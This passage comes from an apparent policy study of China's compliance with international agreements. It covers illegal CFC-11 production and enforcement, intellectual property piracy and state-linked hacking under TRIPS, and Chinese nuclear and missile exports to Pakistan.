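Chinese foam makers had already replaced CFC-11, mostly with a less harmful gas called HCFC-141b. EIA attributes their return to CFC-11 to the combined effect of two sound policies. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, which increased demand for insulation. In 2013 it began to restrict HCFC-141b, which the Protocol also phases out. The price of the legal gas rose, and CFC-11 was cheaper and made good foam. Shao Changying, an official at Shandong's environment office, gave the same explanation in a 2017 article for a Chinese trade journal. Safer alternatives existed, but many small manufacturers did not know of them or would not pay to convert their equipment.

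The ministry had concentrated on the 50 or so licensed producers rather than the many small and medium-sized firms that made foam, which would have cost far more to inspect. Yang points out that suppliers sold the gas already blended into a liquid called "white agent", so an inspector could not detect it without testing the mixture. Regulators had not expected anyone to go back to CFC-11 and had neither the equipment nor the procedures to find it. The law also needed clarifying, and the ministry did not state until September 2019 that the offence of producing without a quota licence covered chemicals that China had already phased out.

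The makers of the gas were even harder to find. A CFC-11 plant fits into a village workshop, unlike the large data centres that an AI treaty would have to cover. Liu Le, a refrigeration expert in Shandong, told officials in 2017 that many such businesses had no registration or even a name, and that some moved regularly. Shao wrote that only a few of the suspects in recent cases had been punished as they deserved.

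### China's response

At a meeting of the treaty's parties in July 2018, China's delegation praised the scientists' work but denounced EIA for spreading "baseless accusations" drawn from unreliable social media data. By then the authorities had followed up on 19 companies that EIA had reported. They said they had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one, and were still investigating the other nine. The same month, the ministry promised "zero tolerance" for illegal production and use, according to China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance*.

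China then ran a nationwide inspection campaign, which it described to the other parties in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and tested products from 394 of them with portable detectors. They found CFC-11 at ten companies, according to Yang, and after laboratory tests they fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000. In the summer of 2019 they inspected another 656 companies in 11 provinces and sent samples from 37 for further testing.

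The authorities also demolished two secret production sites in July 2018. One was behind a seafood workshop in Dandong, Liaoning, and contained two sets of equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, but no production records. The other was in an idle plant in Mengzhou, Henan, where officials found 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11. In May 2019 they destroyed a third site, also in Henan, with 13 tonnes.

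China's tone had changed by November 2018, when its delegation told the other parties that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". The government later invited EIA to events in China. It still disputed the scale of the problem, and in May 2019 a ministry spokesman said that investigations had found no large-scale illegal use. The New York Times (2021) reported that policy documents and court judgments show the government cracked down while denying that there had ever been a serious problem.

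The first criminal verdict that the government publicised came in 2020. A court in Zhejiang convicted Minghe, an insulation maker in Huzhou, and its legal representative, Qi Erming. *Nation sees 1st criminal verdict for pollution harmful to ozone* (Hou, 2020) reported that the case involved 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11. Qi knew that the chemical was banned, according to the court summary in InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law. He received ten months in prison and a fine of 50,000 yuan. The company's fine was 700,000 yuan, or about 820 yuan (less than $120) for each tonne it had used. But the authorities also confiscated 1.4 million yuan of profit, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. In a separate civil case in the province, a company had to pay more than 460,000 yuan for ecological damage, according to ClientEarth's *China's first climate change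 public interest case could herald new era*.

China took longer to stiffen penalties. It told the parties in 2019 that it would finish revising its regulation on ozone-depleting substances in 2020, but the amended version, which substantially raises penalties and adds new offences, came in 2024.

Emissions fell much sooner. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly their level before the rise. A companion paper covered eastern China, where emissions fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to 5,000 in 2019, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021). That was about 60 per cent of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points. Montzka and colleagues say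 that stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the global decline. The pandemic cannot explain it, because emissions had already fallen before the end of 2019.

### The missing production

The inspectors found very little CFC-11 compared with what the atmosphere implied.

| Quantity of CFC-11 | Tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| On site in Mengzhou, July 2018 | 29.9 | UNEP |
| On site in the second Henan plant, May 2019 | 13 | UNEP |
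| Destroyed by the authorities, 2010 to mid-2018 | 84 | Caixin |
| Used by Minghe over three years | 849.5 | Hou |
| Made by one Shandong company, November 2011 to October 2012 | 1,102 | Caixin |
| Extra emissions from eastern China, per year, 2014–2017 | about 7,000 | Dialogue Earth |
| Extra emissions worldwide, per year, 2014–2016 | about 13,000 | Montzka and colleagues |
| Unreported production worldwide, per year, 2013–2018 | 25,000–100,000 | Montzka and colleagues |

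The 29.9 tonnes equal about a day and a half of eastern China's extra emissions. Production must have been larger than emissions, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years. One industry estimate is that it was two to four times as large, which would mean 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year in eastern China alone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the inspectors, since a seizure captures only what is on the premises that day. The Shandong company made 1,102 tonnes in a year, so a plant of that size would have produced 29.9 tonnes in about ten days. Even so, supplying eastern China's estimated production would have taken between a dozen and two dozen such plants running all year, and the campaigns of 2018 and 2019 found three sites. EIA concluded that the known sites could not account for the estimated output, and Montzka and colleagues also noted how little production the inspections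 had uncovered.

So inspectors missed most of the plants, and many may have closed or moved before the inspections began. Making CFC-11 also releases carbon tetrachloride and a related gas, CFC-12, and measurements of both indicate that production in eastern China was already declining in 2017–2018, according to NOAA. The national campaign began only in August 2018, three months after the first *Nature* paper and a month after EIA's report, so any owner who followed the news had time to dismantle the equipment. The delay may also explain why 18 of the 21 firms that answered EIA admitted using CFC-11, while officials found it at only 10 of the 394 firms whose products they tested.

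Some owners may have known more about coming inspections than the news reported. Staff at an insulation factory in Hebei told EIA that they received tips before central government inspectors came, and that workers then hid the materials. A manager at a legitimate chemical company told The New York Times that "local governments turn a blind eye", and the newspaper reported that local Communist Party officials sometimes protected illicit producers. These accounts come from a few people in the trade and don't show how common protection was. But someone must have told the factory when inspectors were coming, and if local officials did, the tips are attributable to China.

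### Weak policing or tolerance

The small hidden workshops do not look like a government project, so the question is whether Beijing tolerated them. It knew that illegal production existed. The ministry counted 14 cases between 2010 and mid-2018. Shandong's environment officials wrote in 2016 of "quite vigorous" illegal production, and Shao's article a year later described a large volume of illegal CFC-11 in the foam industry. The speed of the recovery also counts against the government, because if determined enforcement could cut eastern China's emissions by two-thirds in about two years, the government could presumably have done so earlier.

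However, the authorities could have known of 14 cases without knowing that the country was emitting thousands of extra tonnes a year. China had no network that could measure the total, and the foreign scientists who did measure it published nothing on the rise until 2018. The authorities had also begun to act before then. By 2015, Shandong said it had shut 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical in two years. In January 2018, four months before the first *Nature* paper, the central government tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride. It had little to gain from the breach, since the savings went to small foam makers, while the government had received hundreds of millions of dollars to comply and suffered the damage to its reputation.

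This evidence fits a failure of enforcement, with local protection in some places, better than toleration by the central government. The denials of 2018 and 2019 change that judgement little, because the government would have had reason to play down the numbers whether it was complicit or only embarrassed.

The lack of control over the raw material is harder to excuse. Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes roughly 1.1 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so the illegal plants in eastern China would have needed well over 10,000 tonnes of it a year. Only 16 companies in China produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, and they are the obvious source. In June 2019 the ministry began sending teams to all 16, and for the next four months it kept inspectors there every day, in two-week shifts. It also required the companies to install meters that report their output online. Although the ministry could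 not have watched every foam maker, it could have monitored these 16 companies years earlier. A court applying the due diligence standard would probably consider this delay the ministry's main fault.

No court or treaty body has had to decide. Yang says China's later openness and its reports to the parties helped it avoid a formal finding and any penalty.

### HFC-23, methyl bromide and new monitoring stations

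CFC-11 had largely disappeared from the parties' agenda by 2021, but Yang reports that rising levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting fumigant, again drew suspicion to China in 2023 and 2024. Yang treats both as potential violations, not proven ones. *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park et al., 2023) used atmospheric measurements of the kind that had exposed CFC-11.

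HFC-23 poses a different enforcement problem. It is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which China may continue to produce as a raw material for other chemicals. The locations of many HCFC-22 plants are known, so a government can hardly say that it did not know where to look. The factories also respond to financial incentives. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, an earlier UN carbon-credit scheme, some firms deliberately made extra HFC-23 to earn credits for burning it. Without such payments, a firm saves money by releasing the gas. At the parties' meeting in 2024, the United States proposed a decision on HFC-23 emissions, China responded with its own draft, and negotiators settled on a compromise text.

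The parties have been slower to improve the monitoring on which all these findings depend. One party called it alarming that outsiders, not the treaty's own institutions, had detected the CFC-11 emissions. Atmospheric monitoring is powerful verification because it requires neither the suspected country's permission nor its reports. It also let scientists confirm that emissions had fallen, which Chinese inspection reports could not have done. But the first paper appeared five years after the rise began, and few stations can detect emissions from India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. In 2021 NOAA still could not say which regions had caused the part of the CFC-11 increase that did not come from eastern China.

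In 2019 the parties asked their scientific panel to identify the gaps in monitoring. Five years later they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations. They have also discussed stronger licensing of controlled chemicals to combat illegal trade. China planned to build its own stations from 2021 and begin measurements in 2022, but in 2024 Yang described the network as a future task. Yang warns that illegal producers can move to places with less monitoring, so better coverage of eastern China alone might only push them elsewhere.

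## Intellectual property in China: pirate factories and state hackers

Until 2018, Chinese officials could say that they did not know how much CFC-11 their country was making, but they could hardly have claimed ignorance of pirated films and software. *Copyrights* (Dimitrov, 2009) describes hawkers selling them on street overpasses in Guangzhou and outside a ticket booth at the Great Wall. Private counterfeiters made these copies, often under the protection of local officials. In the same years, Chinese army officers were breaking into American companies' computers to steal designs and business plans. Foreign governments often describe both as Chinese theft of intellectual property, but Beijing had outlawed the copying, while it employed the hackers itself.

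### What TRIPS requires

The TRIPS agreement sets minimum standards for protecting patents, copyrights, trademarks and similar rights. It binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in 2001. Governments must give rights holders a way to stop infringement, and they must treat the worst infringement as a crime.

Article 41.1 requires members to provide enforcement procedures that permit effective action against infringement and deter further infringement. Article 61 requires criminal procedures and penalties for wilful trademark counterfeiting or copyright piracy "on a commercial scale". The penalties must be heavy enough to deter and match those for crimes of similar gravity.

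Article 41.5 weakens these duties considerably. The enforcement chapter does not require members to set up special courts for intellectual property or to devote any particular share of their enforcement resources to it. A government can therefore pass all the laws that TRIPS requires, hire very few people to enforce them, and still argue that it complies.

It is unclear how far that argument goes. When the United States later took China to the WTO, Argentina contended that Article 41.5 makes the duty in Article 41.1 relative. Australia read Article 61 as an obligation of result that requires members to prosecute actively. The panel recorded both views in its report, the World Trade Organization's *China* (2009), but did not rule on either. TRIPS has no numerical limit like the ozone treaty's cap on tonnes, which lets parties say when lax policing has become a breach.

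### How local officials protected the copiers

By 2012 most observers thought China's laws generally complied with TRIPS, according to Mercurio's *The Protection and Enforcement of Intellectual Property in China* (2012). The long-standing problem was enforcement. Soon after China signed a 1992 intellectual property agreement with the United States, a senior official in Guangdong told a visiting American trade official that "Beijing's agreement" was irrelevant in the province.

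The official had a point, because Beijing's ministries had little authority over provincial agencies. Andrew Mertha, a political scientist who interviewed investigators and scholars in China, explains the chain of command in *Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (Mertha 2007). A province has the same rank as a ministry. Each agency takes binding orders from only one superior, which for most was the local government, so the ministry in Beijing could only offer guidance. From late 1998 Beijing freed some commercial agencies from county and city control, but it put them under their provincial headquarters, which still did not answer to the ministry.

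Local officials also had more pressing work than enforcing intellectual property rights, because their superiors graded them mainly on economic growth, tax collection, poverty relief and the one-child policy. Local governments also funded the courts and often ignored rulings that interfered with their economic plans.

The enforcement agencies had their own reasons to be lenient with counterfeiters. The Administration for Industry and Commerce, the main agency against fake trademarks, was funded partly by fees from local businesses and lost income whenever it closed one. Mertha (2006) added in *Testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that some of its offices took kickbacks. Around 1994, a rival agency for product quality also began to raid counterfeiters. The two agencies competed for fines and for money from foreign brands, which paid for trucks and overtime.

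This competition produced more raids but few prosecutions. Neither agency wanted to hand cases to the police, because a counterfeiter in prison pays no more fines. In 2003 Chinese agencies handled 51,851 trademark cases outside the courts and turned over 96, or about 0.2 per cent. Mercurio cites official figures for 2000 that show nearly the same rate, with 45 referrals out of 22,001 cases. Mertha also reports that prosecutors took up 2 to 2.5 per cent of trademark cases in 2002. That rate is still low, but it is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless many prosecutions began without a referral.

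The copyright enforcement system was much weaker. About 200 people nationwide worked on copyright full time, one for every six million citizens. Below the provincial level, the culture bureaucracy handled copyright, and its market inspectors mainly looked for pornography and attacks on the Communist Party and gave pirated Hollywood films low priority.

Some local governments invested in the trade. In 1982 the city of Yiwu, in Zhejiang, put $10 million into a wholesale market for small household goods. *Counterfeiting and China's Economic Development* (Chow 2006) reports that by 1996 the market had more than 24,000 booths and revenues of $2.2 billion. In the 1990s it paid nearly 26 per cent of the city's taxes. Daniel Chow, a law professor who had worked in Yiwu for a brand owner, estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the goods on sale were counterfeit or infringing. This was his impression,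 and he had a client to protect, but the city's reliance on the market for taxes is enough to explain why it would not have wanted a serious crackdown. Because a city government is a state organ, its investment in the market was also an act of the Chinese state.

Beijing responded to complaints with large enforcement campaigns. Dimitrov (2009) points out in *Regulating the Quality of Enforcement* that China had the highest volume of intellectual property enforcement per capita in the world, yet piracy did not fall appreciably. He blames the poor quality of enforcement, which he traces to decentralised agencies, unclear jurisdictions and the pressure to enforce. A review of his book, *Piracy and the State*, contrasts campaigns "full of sound and fury" with enforcement that is transparent, consistent and fair. Outsiders who judge a government's good faith by its number of raids may therefore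 be badly misled.

### Whether Beijing could have stopped it

At a hearing of a US congressional commission in June 2006, Mertha and Chow disagreed about whether China lacked the ability or the will to protect intellectual property. Mertha believed that most of China's top leaders sincerely wanted to protect it, if only for the sake of Chinese innovation, but that the state could sustain only two or three major campaigns over the long term, one of which was population control. Chow thought that Beijing could bring counterfeiting under control within a year or two, as it had done with smuggling in the 1990s. In his view, it lacked the will because a crackdown would deprive millions of people of their livelihoods and might cause unrest.

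James Shinn, a political commentator whom Mercurio quotes, found it laughable that Beijing claimed it could not control 50 factories making pirate CDs. If they had been copying a documentary on the Tiananmen Square protest instead of *The Lion King*, he said, their managers would have been in prison. The legal scholar Peter Yu replied that fake merchandise for the 2008 Olympics was still easy to find, even though Beijing had every reason to protect its own Olympic symbols.

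Mertha's argument partly supports Chow's. If Beijing could run two or three big campaigns, it chose to leave piracy out. It knew about the copying and could have suppressed much of it by giving up something it valued more. If the copying put China in breach of TRIPS, this looks more like a tolerated breach than the CFC-11 case does. However, the Olympic fakes suggest that Chow's estimate of a year or two was optimistic.

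Weak control over the provinces also cannot explain the government's own conduct. Mercurio reports that most government computers ran pirated software. The government could have bought licences for them. In 2009 it briefly required all new computers to carry a filtering program called Green Dam, which contained about 3,000 lines of code from an American company's product.

Patents may be different. Mercurio writes that Chinese companies copied foreign technology with relative impunity, "if not encouragement", for instance in wind turbines and large infrastructure projects. Some observers suspect a deliberate strategy to catch up with foreign competitors, but Mercurio acknowledges that this is speculation.

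### The American case at the WTO

The United States began its case, DS362, in April 2007. Canada, the European Union, Japan and Mexico later joined, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report on China IP Protection* (2009). The United States challenged China's laws on three points and did not ask the panel to decide whether China enforced them well enough.

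The first was a rule that denied copyright to works that Chinese censors had banned. The United States won this claim because the panel held that China could censor a book but still had to protect its copyright. It also won part of its customs claim, because Chinese customs officers could auction seized counterfeits after removing the false trademark, which TRIPS forbids except in exceptional circumstances. That win was limited because the relevant TRIPS article did not apply to exports, which foreign brands increasingly feared.

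The most important claim concerned the thresholds below which copying was not a crime in China. It could still lead to administrative fines.

| Offence | Minimum for prosecution |
|---|---|
| Using one counterfeit trademark | Turnover of 50,000 yuan (about $6,250) or profit of 30,000 yuan |
| Using two or more counterfeit trademarks | Turnover of 30,000 yuan or profit of 20,000 yuan |
| Knowingly selling goods with counterfeit trademarks | Sales of 50,000 yuan |
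| Copying or distributing works without permission | Turnover of 50,000 yuan, profit of 30,000 yuan or 500 copies (1,000 before April 2007) |
| Knowingly selling pirated copies | Profit of 100,000 yuan |

The United States argued that anyone who copies for financial return is operating on a commercial scale, and that China therefore had to treat a shop with 499 pirated discs as criminal. China answered that the phrase meant a significant magnitude and left countries some discretion. The panel adopted its own definition, under which piracy is on a commercial scale if it reaches the "magnitude or extent of typical or usual commercial activity" for a given product in a given market. So 500 copies might be a lot for specialised engineering software but very few for pop music.

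This definition decided the claim because it required the United States to show what was typical for some product in China, and the United States had not collected that evidence. The panel gave no weight to the newspaper articles it offered, which had titles such as "Fake Pens Write Their Own Ticket". The United States also submitted records of police raids from a coalition of trade associations. Some raids had found as few as five discs, but the records covered only the stock on the premises that day, not how much the shop sold. The panel noticed better data on Chinese prices and markets in other American exhibits, including a letter from Nintendo. The United States had not relied on those exhibits for this claim, and the panel refused to make the argument on its behalf.

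By China's own figures, the 50,000-yuan threshold was 0.84 per cent of an average retail company's annual revenue, and about 29 per cent for the smallest household retailers. The panel found these averages too broad to settle the matter, since they did not refer to any particular product.

The United States also claimed that pirates kept their stock just below the limit to avoid prosecution. The claim was plausible, and it could be tested because China lowered the limit from 1,000 copies to 500. If pirates had been adjusting to the law, a much larger share of seizures should have fallen below 500 copies after the change, but the share was almost as high before it. Shops may have kept small stocks regardless of the limit. Mertha observed that small stocks also kept fines low.

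The way sales were counted toward the thresholds may have mattered more in practice. Courts could add up a counterfeiter's sales over several years, but not sales that an agency had already penalized. Agencies already preferred fines, and one that fined a counterfeiter every few months could keep him below the criminal limit indefinitely.

The panel found only that the United States had failed to prove that the thresholds violated TRIPS, not that they complied. The American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards* makes this distinction and suggests a way to bring a stronger case. It also suggests a possible way to challenge China's practice. Although the panel had said that a duty to "have" authority to destroy fakes is not a duty to exercise it, a complainant might still show that officials never use the power. The proof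 would be hard to assemble. Many of the companies with the best data were unwilling to help because, by Chow's account, they feared retaliation against their businesses in China.

Both governments said they were satisfied. The US Trade Representative's *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel Report in China* (2009) announced a formal ruling against China, while Third World Network reported that China's commerce ministry welcomed the finding on thresholds. In 2010 China removed the offending sentence from its copyright law. This fitted an older pattern. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Mertha's book, foreign governments had helped to shape China's patent and copyright laws but had little direct effect on enforcement. Trademark owners who hired investigators inside China had more.

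### Hackers in uniform

The hackers of Unit 61398 belonged to the People's Liberation Army, so they didn't need a city government to shelter them. In *APT1* (2013), the American security firm Mandiant traced thefts from at least 141 organisations to the part of Shanghai where the unit had its headquarters. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking Westinghouse, US Steel, SolarWorld and other victims. They alleged that one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for power plant pipework while Westinghouse was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company.

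Chatham House lists Unit 61398 among the hacker groups that are part of a state's own apparatus, so an accuser does not need to meet the direction-or-control test that applies to private hackers. Nobody has published an order from the Chinese leadership to steal from Westinghouse, and some officers may have taken work on the side. But years of intrusions by a military unit for the benefit of state-owned companies are hard to explain as a failure of policing.

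It was less clear which rule the hackers had broken. TRIPS mainly governs how a state protects rights within its own territory, and international law has no general ban on espionage. The United States, which spies extensively itself, wanted a narrower rule against stealing secrets to help companies compete.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. This was a political commitment, not a treaty. "Conduct" covers hacking that a government orders, and "knowingly support" covers help to private hackers. A government that only ignores private hackers, the third step on Healey's scale, would not obviously break the pledge, although the two sides also promised to cooperate in investigating cybercrime from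 their territory. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would not have prohibited the theft of millions of US government personnel records discovered earlier that year.

### Fewer intrusions, or better hidden ones

Intrusions did fall. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security firm FireEye, examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that the groups' activity had dropped by about 90 per cent within two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it.

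FireEye gave several other reasons. Xi was reorganising the army and tightening his control over it, which probably curbed officers who had been hacking for private clients. The 2014 charges had embarrassed Beijing, and by 2015 Washington was threatening sanctions. The work may also have passed from the army to the more careful hackers of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Security firms count only the intrusions they detect, so a shift from clumsy attacks to skilful ones would also lower the count. Another firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge.

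Later American charges mostly concerned the security service. In December 2018 prosecutors accused two men of hacking more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in association with the ministry's bureau in Tianjin. US officials said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. In 2020 prosecutors charged two others with stealing trade secrets for more than a decade, sometimes for the ministry and sometimes for their own profit.

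These are accusations, and few of the defendants will ever face a court. Xu Yanjun, a ministry officer whom Belgium extradited in 2018, is an exception. An Ohio jury convicted him in 2021 of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. He worked mainly by cultivating an employee, so the case is better evidence of the ministry's commercial interests than of its hacking, but it did hold up under cross-examination.

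### The hackers for hire at i-Soon

Private contractors make the government's role harder to classify. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, on the software site GitHub. The files included contracts, sales brochures and staff complaints about low pay. Most of i-Soon's customers were police and security agencies.

In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon hacked some targets at the authorities' request and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it found. They say it dealt with at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

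The same company could therefore commit both state and private acts in the same week. i-Soon was acting on the state's instructions when a bureau asked for a particular inbox, but it was acting privately when it stole data first and looked for a buyer afterwards. A bureau that bought such data did not necessarily adopt the theft in the legal sense. The contracts that would distinguish the two cases are usually secret, though the leak exposed some of i-Soon's. Even without ordering any thefts, a government that regularly buys stolen data encourages more of them.

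However, i-Soon's alleged victims were mainly foreign ministries, news organisations, religious groups and critics of the Chinese government. Hacking such targets is espionage and repression, which the 2015 pledge does not cover. The affair shows how Chinese agencies use contractors, but it adds little to the evidence that they steal for Chinese companies.

### Denials and current assessments

China denies state hacking for commercial gain and says it is a major victim of cyber attacks. It called the 2014 charges fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. Documents from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, support its claim to be a victim, as they revealed that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2025 China accused the same agency of attacking the Asian Winter Games in Harbin and the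 centre that keeps the country's official time. Washington says that it does not pass stolen secrets to American companies. China's accusations don't contradict that claim, but outsiders can't easily check either it or China's denials. Governments on both sides hold back evidence because, as Chatham House notes, publishing it may expose their sources.

American officials have not changed their view of either problem. In April 2025 the US Trade Representative kept China on its priority watch list for intellectual property. That August, *How Chinese Online Marketplaces Fuel Counterfeits* (2025), a report by ITIF, a Washington think tank, cited an industry estimate that counterfeits cost the US government $13.5 billion in tax revenue. ITIF cautioned that the figure may be too high, since it appears to assume that every buyer of a fake would otherwise have bought the real thing from an American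 shop. According to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a lobby group, Chow still held during a panel on ITIF's findings that China "has no interest" in eradicating a trade that supports local economies.

The US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries warned about intrusions into telecoms networks around the world. They named three Chinese technology companies that they said supplied China's army and Ministry of State Security with products and services for hacking.

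## Chinese nuclear and missile exports: state companies and a private broker

China's exporters of nuclear and missile technology are harder to classify as state or private than the hackers of Unit 61398, who were soldiers. In the 1990s most of the suspected sellers were state-owned companies, which are legally separate from the government; later, most were private traders. The United States made most of the accusations. Some findings would have automatically triggered sanctions under American law, so the US government had reasons to be careful about making them.

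### What China had promised

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1992 as one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises. These five are legally bound not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states "in any way" to make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Peaceful nuclear trade remains lawful, normally under safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

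China's promises about missiles had much less legal force. The Missile Technology Control Regime, set up by a group of supplier states in 1987, consists of voluntary guidelines. They cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and the parts and equipment for making them. China has never joined, but in November 1991 and February 1992 it tentatively promised to follow the guidelines, and it reaffirmed this in 1994. The promise was vague. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2006), by an analyst at the same research service, records that the State Department said in 1996 that the promise covered both the guidelines and the attached list of controlled goods. In 2000 a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress the promise covered only the guidelines.

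The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* pointed out in 1996 that missile sales could break Chinese pledges and American laws without violating any treaty. China maintained that it had not violated any international agreement. Outsiders still had to work out what the Chinese government had known and wanted, as they would in judging a treaty breach.

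UN sanctions on Iran came later and bound every member state. In Resolution 1737 of December 2006, the Security Council required states to take the necessary measures to prevent supplies to Iran's enrichment and missile programmes from their territory or by their nationals. This is an obligation of conduct that expressly covers private traders. The Council eased the sanctions after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and whether they are in force again is now disputed.

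### The ring magnets

In February 1996 *The Washington Times* disclosed intelligence reports that a Chinese company had sold about 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory of A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. The magnets were parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Pakistan's enrichment programme was not under safeguards. China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, sold the magnets for about $70,000 and shipped them between late 1994 and mid-1995.

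China would neither confirm nor deny the sale. Its officials said any such deal would have been a routine commercial transaction, unlikely to interest anyone senior. They also argued that the magnets were not on the "trigger list" of goods that suppliers may export only under safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, the United States conceded that the magnets were not listed, but held that any help towards a nuclear weapon went against the spirit of the treaty. It could also have cited the treaty's text, since the words "in any way" are not limited to listed goods.

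American law required sanctions if the Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, determined that China had "willfully" exported sensitive nuclear weapons technology. John Deutch, the head of the CIA, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. But officials from Commerce, Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office replied that there was no solid proof.

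On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Christopher had concluded that there was ample evidence of the sale but no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew of it. The next day China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities without safeguards. The agreement had no enforcement procedures, and China did not admit to the sale.

The finding also suited American business. Westinghouse had deals pending with China National Nuclear Corporation, and Boeing stood to lose from broad sanctions. Christopher had already stopped the Export-Import Bank, which lends to buyers of American goods, from financing new deals in China for a month. In the same week, Washington was preparing to decide on separate sanctions over Chinese piracy of software and films. Officials denied any link, but the Los Angeles Times called the government's reluctance to impose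 sanctions in the magnet case an open secret. The agencies that doubted the proof were also the ones that dealt with trade and finance. They may have been right, but a finding of wilful conduct would have been expensive, unlike a finding of ignorance.

The finding had some basis. A $70,000 sale might well escape a minister's notice, and Pakistan could probably have made the magnets itself. The pledge also covered future sales, whereas sanctions would have punished a past one. But the American test was narrower than the one in international law, under which approval by even a junior official would have counted as an act of the Chinese state. China could also have been at fault for failing to control exports, since it issued its nuclear export regulations only in September 1997 and its rules for nuclear goods with civilian uses in June 1998.

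Later reports strengthened the critics' case. In October 1996 the press described a CIA report that the same subsidiary had sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to Pakistani nuclear facilities that were not under safeguards. The CIA reportedly thought the deal "probably" needed senior approval and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about its destination. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its May promise, and did not say publicly whether the transfer came before the promise or violated the NPT.

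In January 1998 the subsidiary was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical with nuclear uses, again under false papers. Washington protested and Beijing stopped the sale, according to press accounts that Kan cites. These accounts rest largely on leaks, but if they are right, one state-owned firm was behind three suspect deals in about four years, and Beijing could stop the firm when it wanted to.

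### The M-11 missiles

The evidence of state involvement is stronger for the M-11, a Chinese ballistic missile that just reaches the limits in the missile guidelines. In June 1991 the first Bush administration imposed sanctions on Chinese entities for transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan. It waived them in March 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines. In August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan, and imposed new sanctions that blocked some satellite exports. It lifted these in November 1994, after Foreign Minister Qian Qichen signed a joint statement promising not to export such missiles.

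China's central government very probably approved the M-11 missile transfers, although no order for them is public and the American sanctions named companies and agencies. A company might sell ring magnets without asking anyone, since they also go into stereos and windscreen wipers, but ballistic missiles have no civilian buyers and governments normally control who receives them. China's foreign minister also negotiated over future missile exports as something his government could stop. Selling weapons technology was already state policy. A US intelligence estimate of 1983 reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, had told its ministries in late 1979 to begin selling surpluses abroad to earn foreign currency.

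Washington was also slow to say that China had delivered complete missiles to Pakistan. Its sanctions of 1991 and 1993 concerned components and technology, and a finding that China had delivered complete missiles would have required much heavier ones. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, testified in 1998 that China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992, eight months after the first waiver of sanctions. US intelligence agencies publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles. Five days later the State Department said that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet made a determination. Some people argued that sanctions did not apply because the missiles were still in their crates.

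By then a finding would also have hurt American satellite companies, because Congress had put satellites back on the list of exports that the heavier sanctions blocked. A Senate committee accused the administration of using "bureaucratic maneuvers" to delay the decision. Its chairman, Senator Jesse Helms, reportedly agreed to confirm a State Department nominee in exchange for a decision. On 21 November 2000 the administration found that Chinese entities had transferred complete systems and components, but it waived the sanctions in the same announcement because China had made a new promise.

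China may also have found a way around its earlier promise not to export missiles, which did not clearly rule out exporting the means to make them. According to a leaked American estimate from 1996, China gave Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory, although analysts disagreed about whether the factory would make whole missiles or only major parts.

### From state companies to private traders

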